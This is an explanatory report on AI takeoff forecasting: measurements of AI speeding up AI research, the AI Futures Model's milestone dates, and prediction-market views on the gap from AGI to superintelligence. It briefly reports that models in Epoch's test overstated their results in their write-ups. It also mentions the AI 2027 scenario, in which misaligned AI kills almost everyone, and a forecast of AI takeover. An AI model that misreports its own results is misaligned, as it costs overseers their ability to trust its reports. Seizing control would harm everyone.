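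The two inputs also describe different periods. The benchmark scores cover the whole year from October 2025, whereas the 80 per cent is a judgement about October 2026. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

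Even a speedup of 1.7 was more than most forecasters had expected so soon. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in Lifland's group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 per cent. The group has since moved its forecast dates earlier. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

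### Self-reports and timed trials

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

AI can have a large effect on researchers but a modest one on the company's progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubling in the pace of AI progress to estimate how much faster algorithms are improving. AI progress comes from bigger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and the training runs kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.

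The next step assumes that researchers' labour and computers for experiments matter equally. If the computers stay the same, making algorithms improve twice as fast then takes four times (2²) as much labour, and making them improve three times as fast takes nine times (3²) as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10.

That is close to the staff's 12, but the agreement deserves little weight. Applying the same two steps to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, gives 2.6 to 25, which is wide enough to fit almost any self-report.

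METR has good reason to distrust self-reports. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards estimated that it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

Later models do seem to speed developers up, but METR can no longer measure the effect well. It began a second trial in August 2025 and found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. In February 2026, METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working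 at once.

| Whose work | Speedup | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, early 2025 | 0.84 (they believed 1.25) | Randomised trial |
| Open-source developers, from August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low | Randomised trial that many developers avoided |
| People in a METR survey, early 2026 | 3 for speed, 1.4 to 2 for value | Self-report |
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 4 | Self-report |
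| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | Slack polls |
| Anthropic's model development, October 2026 | 2 (1.3 to 3), of which AI about 1.7 | Benchmarks, internal data and interviews |

METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, in the third row, asked about speed and value separately. People can do a job three times as fast without their work becoming three times as valuable, because some of the tasks AI speeds up were hardly worth doing before. METR suspected that even the lower figures were too high, and its own staff gave some of the lowest estimates.

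The measurement in the fourth row drew strong criticism. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for the exact wording of Anthropic's question and how long people had spent answering. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it had too few respondents and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

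Measures of output don't rely on people's own estimates of their productivity. METR's July 2026 note on Anthropic starts from an eightfold rise in the amount of code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, for research as a whole. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer programs than people would for the same job, or programs nobody uses, the true speedup is lower.

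### How much research AI does by itself

OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without help. It published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and EconoTimes summarises them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent).

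Agents fail at more than half of these tasks, even though METR's time horizon has reached 27 hours. This is partly because OpenAI's figure excludes tasks that agents finished with a little human help. OpenAI's researchers also know their own systems, while METR's contractors were new to each task. If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast as the contractors, a 27-hour task would take them 1.5 to 5.5 hours, which is roughly the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time.

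OpenAI's estimates have weaknesses too. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in OpenAI's series, an AI judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so success rates could stay flat despite large improvements.

Other OpenAI figures show how heavily researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). By August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more computing power to run them on.

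High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. That share may understate their role in planning, since a decision about what to study next can fit in one sentence.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and what counts as "led" is a matter of judgement. If Claude had done 26 per cent of the work and people had done the rest no faster than before, total output would have been 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what people could have done alone. Any speedup beyond that would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

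Two independent tests suggest why people still lead most AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully match the human method and already knew about it.

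In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The tests covered only one training method and two research questions, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the results are consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic. METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might. AI that programs and runs experiments quickly can speed up a team a great deal even if people still supply the best ideas.

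### Signs of a fast or a slow takeoff

Longer time horizons, more AI-written code, higher spending on agents and a doubling of research speed would all come before either a fast or a slow takeoff. If Anthropic stayed at double speed, it would make as much progress in the next two years as it would have made in four at the old rate. If the speedup instead doubled every year, from 2 to 4 and then to 8, the company would make almost nine years' worth of progress in the same period.

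The most useful new evidence would therefore be a second METR measurement using the same method. A speedup of about 4 in late 2027 would suggest a fast takeoff, while one still about 2 would suggest a slow one. A single repeat might not settle the question, because if it were as uncertain as the first, an estimate of 4 would have a range of 2.6 to 6, which overlaps with the current range of 1.3 to 3.

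A constant speedup would also be less reassuring than it sounds, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic needs ever more help from AI to stay at double speed, unless it adds people or computers faster than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on how the gains from better software compare with the growing difficulty of research, and one year of data isn't enough to tell.

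If a company's AI progress kept accelerating without additional computers, that would be much stronger evidence for a software intelligence explosion than if the company were also adding computers.

Repeating Epoch's test with methods that new models have not seen would show whether those models still depend on people for ideas. If they matched the human method without help, one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff would be gone. If they kept failing while their time horizons grew to hundreds of hours, human judgement would look like a lasting bottleneck.

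The other half of the evidence is economic growth outside AI companies. A fast takeoff would be more likely if AI research were running at five times its old speed while productivity in most other industries grew as usual. If research stayed at about twice its old speed for several years while economic growth climbed well above its normal rate, the takeoff would look slow.

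## Models that project dates from trends

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed describes the recent past. To turn that or any other measurement into a forecast date, a modeller has to assume how the trend will continue and what level counts as reaching the milestone. Nobody knows either exactly, so the modeller gives each uncertain input a range of values. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates when AI would reach the milestone, and repeats this many times. If AI reaches the milestone before 2030 in 30 per cent of the runs, the model's forecast is a 30 per cent chance of arrival before 2030. The spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller included, and an error in an equation affects every run.

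### From the brain to benchmarks

The earliest models projected when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with his estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. In 1988 he used this comparison to project AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind) used the same approach around 2000, and both projected AGI for the late 2020s.

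In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra computing power. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than events. Much of the forecast therefore depended on her judgement about the inputs.

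Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, use the same method to estimate how much computing AGI needs, but also account for AI speeding up research before AGI arrives. Davidson's model projected AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer data the model's median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE projects AGI in 2034 with its median settings.

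A much cruder method extrapolates revenue and ignores the technology. In late 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off long before that point, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

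### How the AI Futures Model sets its first milestone

The AI Futures Project defines the endpoint of its forecast by AI's performance instead of by comparison with the brain. Its model, first published in December 2025, simulates a leading AI company whose effective compute grows as it adds computers and finds better algorithms. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which automates more of the company's coding and research, so effective compute grows faster. In the model, growth in computers and staff can also slow because chip production, investment, energy and recruitment are limited.

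The first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The authors have to estimate how much effective compute that would take, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* describes the three ways they now do so.

Their original method extends METR's time horizon until it reaches the length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage. Nobody knows that length, and in the first version of the model, Kokotajlo put it at three years of human work and Lifland at 125 years.

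The second method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a year's progress at the current rate. A modeller who expects an Automated Coder to arrive when revenue is 20 times today's level would therefore expect it after a rise of about 20 points, which would take about 16 months. Revenue can also grow for reasons other than better capabilities, such as a company using more of its computers to serve customers. The authors estimate that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year and expect that growth to slow soon.

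The authors give the most weight to the third method, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon, but they find it easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

### Working out a date from coding uplift

A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and five months for (uplift − 1) to double. Subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup. That contribution has to grow from 1 to 19:

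log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from the middle of August 2026, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo weighed conflicting evidence for both the starting uplift and the doubling time. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4, while METR's trial of open-source developers found as little as 1.04. The staff's figure had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

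The date moves a long way when these two inputs change. The table keeps the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20.

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift of 1.2 in August 2026 | Uplift of 2 | Uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | July 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 5 months | May 2029 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| 8 months | January 2031 | June 2029 | May 2028 |

If the nine combinations were equally likely, the median would be May 2028, with a one in three chance of arrival before 2028. The full model works the same way, with many more inputs and combinations. The finishing line matters less than the other two numbers. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months.

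The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI speeds up its own improvement. After considering all three methods and some evidence from outside the model, the authors gave these dates for an Automated Coder in August, in a chart published with *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
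| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their earliest plausible dates are five months apart, but their 90 per cent dates differ by 40 years. They mostly disagree about how long it could take if something goes wrong. Lifland allows for unknown mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. Halstead lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90 per cent to 80, partly to account for unknown problems.

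The three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating where they would lead. But the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about computing power, and the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views.

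### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

An Automated Coder can write the code for experiments very quickly, but the company has a limited number of computers to run them on. In the model, further progress therefore depends on "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland assumes that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times that of a median researcher.

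An AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher and it can also do all the coding. The next two milestones are broader. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or outdoes the best human specialists in nearly all cognitive work. An AI is superintelligent when the gap between it and the best humans reaches twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional. The authors say the model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

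Each run produces a date for every milestone, and the time between two milestones is the length of that part of the takeoff. In some runs, the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, progress slows and superintelligence arrives only once more computers are available.

The AI Futures Model's fastest runs usually depend on research taste improving faster than new ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of AI's abilities then takes less time than the last, even without more computers or better coding. Davidson and Houlden's condition that r exceed 1 makes a similar comparison, but they estimate r from past gains in software efficiency. The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how fast taste improves, for which there is much less data.

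In December 2025, with Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 per cent because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A takeoff measured from human-level AI would be shorter, since an Automated Coder may still be worse than people at most other work.

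The August version made takeoff somewhat slower by simulating the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms. Halstead also adjusted the model's results by hand. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gave each one a 25 per cent chance of having a six-month minimum, in case some steps in research can't be rushed. Both limits apply to the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI.

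Kokotajlo said in December that he did not trust the model very much on arrival dates and trusted it even less on takeoff. He still thought no other single method was better.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The group's first well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding and then improves itself. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to the announcement *Introducing AI 2027*. In one ending, the companies keep racing and misaligned AI kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down enough to switch to a safer kind of AI.

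The year in *AI 2027*'s title came more from Kokotajlo's judgement than from a model. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that it was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. The team finished the numerical forecasts of timelines and takeoff late in the project. Those forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The scenario is therefore best read as one detailed future that its authors found plausible.

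| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder |
| November 2026 | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

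The superhuman coder in the first row is slightly more demanding than an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's old model put it in 2027 or 2028 with median inputs, while its new model of December 2025 gave 2032. Most of the difference came from modeling AI research before full automation more carefully, which lowered the estimated speedup from partly automated research. The group said this correction had changed its authors' views more than any new evidence about AI.

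New evidence mattered more in spring 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited the time horizons of new models. Both authors had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo cut to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. Sales of coding agents were growing quickly too, and Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

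The authors also took into account how events compared with their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which would bring an Automated Coder in 2028. By August they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, which would bring one in mid-2027.

Until August, the authors had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They then decided to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. This assumption explains some of the difference between their dates and other people's, since readers who expect regulation or a pause would expect later dates.

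### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic led to the largest change so far. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder had been January 2030, so his forecast moved more than two years earlier in less than three months.

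The authors give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. A forecaster at 35 per cent has a median arrival date after 2027, while one at 65 per cent has a median in 2027 or earlier. The authors also expect a fairly quick takeoff. If a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI both arrive in 2027, less than a year separates them.

The main reason for the change was the estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that when the group used its model to reproduce the scenario in *AI 2027*, AI reached that level of acceleration only around April 2027. Actual progress was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, after having been behind it on most measures.

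Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up about 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
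| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Extending staff's reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from filtering the model's runs. Hardly any runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs had predicted such a large speedup by November, so the surviving runs are unusual and may have matched the new evidence for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required AI's speedup to have been 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates, because this implied slower growth from May to November than in a typical surviving run.

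Five of the six methods point to 2027, but several rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If METR overestimated AI's contribution, some of the dates would move later together. The authors also investigated why results had differed so much from their August model's predictions, but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

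### Growth that speeds up without limit

Critics of the AI Futures Model object to its default assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, even without AI speeding up research. This superexponential growth makes the time horizon infinite by a definite date.

Kokotajlo defends the idea with a graph of two lines, one for a person's progress on a task and one for an AI's. The person makes 10 units of progress an hour, while the AI makes 100 units immediately but only 5 more each hour. The person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI improves to 9 units an hour, catching up takes 100 hours, and at 9.9 units it takes 1,000. At 10 units the person never catches up, so a modest improvement has made the time horizon infinite.

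A physicist who commented on the model for the AI Futures Project replied that real progress on a task slows down and eventually stops, for people and AI alike. He also thought AI could be superhuman with a finite time horizon. He reasoned that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software does ten years of it, so AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks already exceeds what one person can do. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple, but said the same thing happens with curves that flatten out. He also thought it was reasonable to use ordinary exponential growth with a shorter required time horizon, and the model has a setting for this.

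The table shows how much this choice can matter. It starts from the three-hour time horizon (at an 80 per cent success rate) that METR measured for Mythos Preview in May 2026, and uses a work year of 2,000 hours.

| Growth of the time horizon | Wait for 3 years of work | Wait for 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 44 months | 65 months |
| The first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time | 27 months | 33 months |

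With ordinary exponential growth, Lifland's original requirement of 125 years takes 21 months longer to reach than Kokotajlo's requirement of three years. With superexponential growth it takes only about six months longer, so assuming this kind of growth removes most of the effect of their fortyfold disagreement. The time horizon in the second row becomes infinite after 40 months. The authors adopted coding uplift partly because it depends much less on the assumed shape of growth.

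Other inputs are also hard to check, because only some come from data and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses. Anyone can change the inputs on the model's website to see which ones matter, but this doesn't show whether the guesses are right.

The model would have a more basic problem if Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are right that a software explosion could improve algorithms only about tenfold. The feedback would run out after little more than three doublings, and further progress would then require more computers. A model with a much higher ceiling on algorithmic improvement would therefore predict too fast a takeoff.

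### Doubts about the move to 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have overreacted to METR's report, which he at first endorsed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI.

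Accounting for extra experiments alone would not remove most of AI's contribution. If total progress has doubled and extra experiments contributed a factor of 1.24, that leaves a factor of 2 / 1.24, or about 1.6, for AI and everything else.

Tadepalli's doubts about productivity could make a bigger difference. He had earlier explained AI's share of the acceleration by assuming that it makes each researcher seven times as fast. He calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI, which he finds hard to believe. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 40 per cent of their team's staff, or 30 per cent of its computers, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers from this that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10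 to 12 per cent.

That comparison leaves out whatever help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and Anthropic may use AI better than OpenAI does. Tadepalli himself expects the true speedup to be higher. But if it were close to 1.1, filtering the AI Futures Model for runs with a speedup of 1.7 would select the wrong ones.

He also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have recently caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI had become decisive for progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is suggestive, but DeepMind could have made up for weaker AI with more computers or better ideas, and its rivals may still have a larger lead in unreleased models.

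Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent but, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because AI companies had already said how quickly they were moving.

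Even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 might not lead quickly to AI that beats experts in every field. Tadepalli notes that the AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, while many people with later timelines expect it to depend on data from outside AI companies. A system that excels at designing training runs might still need years of examples and feedback to become an excellent diplomat or adviser to surgeons. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one AI company, so its report gives almost no evidence of how long this step would take.

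## Forecasts of the time from AGI to superintelligence

Thousands of people have forecast when AGI will arrive, but only a few hundred have publicly forecast how long takeoff will last. The median Metaculus forecast is 28 months from weakly general AI to superintelligence. AI researchers' survey answers imply roughly two decades from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to AI that is vastly better than people. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the Metaculus forecast ends at about the level of ability where the researchers' forecast begins.

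### Metaculus on superintelligence and oracles

The 28-month figure comes from *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). The period starts when an AI passes Aguirre's four tests for weakly general AI. It ends when an AI can match or beat the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, either directly or by designing other machines to do it. That includes sport and Nobel-worthy science. This standard requires more physical skill and less intellect than most definitions of superintelligence.

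The median has fallen by a third since November 2024, when casens's question had 283 forecasters.

| Date of reading | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 142 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months | 320 |
| Late Oct 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months | 332 |
| July–Oct 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

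The middle half of the latest forecast includes both a fast takeoff of eight and a half months and a slow one of nearly ten years. Interpolating between the quartiles gives about a 30 per cent chance of a takeoff lasting a year or less. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 12 per cent chance that the gap would exceed 50 years.

A shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence doesn't have to mean faster progress, because AGI may be recorded late. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030 in either case. If somebody shows in 2027 that a general-purpose system can master Montezuma's Revenge, the gap will be three years. If the system could do it in 2027 but nobody demonstrates this until 2029, the gap will be one year, even though AI has advanced at the same speed.

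All four readings predate METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz says several people have changed their forecasts since. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, best known for arguing that takeoff would be slow, expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

In a similar question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), forecasters estimate the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle needs no robot body, so it should be easier to build. The median forecast was 19.7 months in December 2024, with 231 forecasters, and 22.4 months in October 2025, with 240.

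In October 2025, the median forecast for the oracle was about ten months sooner than the median for the AI that can do everything, as expected. The upper quartiles were reversed, at 159 months for the oracle and 135 months for the AI that can do everything. Few people would put the upper quartiles in that order if asked about the two systems together. The most likely explanation is that different people forecast on each question and the oracle question attracted more sceptics.

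### Superintelligence before general AI

The July 2026 median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. Adding 28 months gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the Metaculus median for general AI at the time, November 2030. These forecasts conflict, because an AI that matched the best humans at everything could already assemble a model car, which the Metaculus question on general AI requires.

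The mismatch was larger in late October 2025, when the same sum gave a date of July 2030 for superintelligence and the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, almost three years later. By November 2026, the median for general AI had moved to April 2030. If the other two medians have not changed since the summer, the mismatch is now about three months.

The robotics test could be part of the cause. It delays general AI, while people forecasting superintelligence may be picturing software in a data centre and forgetting that casens's definition includes physical skills. The two forecasts can also be consistent, because general AI requires a public demonstration, and a superintelligent system could exist for months before anyone asked it to build the toy Ferrari in the robotics test.

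The forecasts also come from different groups. About 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of general AI, and 357 have forecast the time from then to superintelligence. People who seek out a question about superintelligence may be more likely than most to expect it soon. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 25 or so of the 357 carry half the total.

A third possible cause is that the median of a total is not generally the sum of the medians of its parts. Suppose the wait for weakly general AI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years, and so is the gap that follows. Each has a median of 2 years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years. The median total is 10 years rather than 4 because a 9-year delay at either stage makes the total at least 10 years.

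Both Metaculus forecasts have long tails like this. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weakly general AI arrives, a rough calculation from the published quartiles puts the median for superintelligence around the start of 2032. That is about two years later than simple addition gives, and clearly after the median for general AI. The same calculation with the October 2025 forecasts gives spring 2033, almost the same as the median for general AI at the time.

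The addition could therefore explain most of the mismatch in both years. But people who expect weakly general AI soon may also expect a short gap, and the stronger that link, the closer the true median is to the simple sum. Metaculus could settle this by asking directly for the date of superintelligence under casens's definition.

### Economic growth after AGI

Metaculus also asks how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI. The median forecast is 7.4 per cent a year, with quartiles of 3.4 and 11.6 per cent, but only 35 people have answered.

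| Yearly growth | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| 3%, roughly the recent rate | 23 to 24 years |
| 7.4%, the Metaculus median | Just under 10 years |
| 11.6%, the upper quartile | A little over 6 years |
| 19%, Christiano's slow takeoff | 4 years |
| 100%, growth in a one-year doubling | 1 year |

The median would be extraordinary by historical standards, but even the upper quartile is well short of the growth that Christiano calls a slow takeoff. If superintelligence follows weakly general AI by 28 months, it may have existed for more than two years when the economy is growing at 7 per cent. Someone could believe both forecasts if they expect shortages of factories, slow adoption or strict regulation to hold the economy back.

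If the 7.4 per cent figure is an average over the whole five years, growth could be much faster in the final year. For example, growth of 3 per cent for four years and 27 per cent in the fifth would give the same average. The forecasters expect a much larger change in jobs. The median forecast among 28 of them is that 40 per cent of Americans will be in work five years after AGI, compared with about 60 per cent in recent years.

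In October 2025, Metaculus also had a question about when world output would first be 25 per cent higher than in any earlier year. The median of 65 forecasters was 3.4 years after AGI, with quartiles of 1.6 years before AGI and 13.7 years after. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast of 7 per cent growth after five years. Both could be right only if growth surged and then slowed within those five years, which few theories of takeoff predict. With so few forecasters, the simplest explanation is again that different people answered the two questions.

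### Manifold's fast-takeoff markets

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence arriving and causing major disruption within six months of AGI. The market's creator requires only one or two examples of disruption, such as large layoffs, new medicines or solutions to old problems in mathematics.

In February 2026, traders put the chance of such a takeoff before 2030 at 20 per cent, down from 42 per cent in March 2025. For this to happen, AGI has to arrive before 2030 and superintelligence has to follow quickly. If traders thought AGI was 40 per cent likely by then, the 20 per cent figure would mean they expected a fast takeoff in half of those cases. They may therefore have lowered the figure since 2025 just because they came to expect AGI later, as other Manifold traders had.

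The Manifold market had 16 traders in March 2025 and 20 in February 2026. In March 2025, its prices put "before 2030" at 42 per cent and "after 2030 or never" at 76 per cent, a total of 118 per cent. A trader could have bet against both for 82 mana and been guaranteed at least 100. But the payout might not have come until 2030, which would have made the return about 4 per cent a year, and apparently nobody thought that was worth the wait. In February 2026, the market still showed a 1.3 per cent chance of a fast takeoff before 2025.

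Another market, *Will six months or fewer elapse between when Manifold declares the achievement of AGI and superintelligence?*, relies on monthly polls of Manifold's users. The interval runs from the first month when more users say that AGI exists than say it doesn't until a majority says that superintelligence exists. According to Manifold, the polls don't define either term, except that the system needn't be able to act on the physical world.

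Using polls avoids arguments about detailed criteria, but it measures how quickly opinion changes. When the market opened, a third of respondents already thought that weak AGI existed. If users call chatbots AGI but reserve "superintelligence" for something godlike, the polls could show a gap of many years even if AI went from matching people to far outdoing them in a month.

### What AI researchers expect after HLMI

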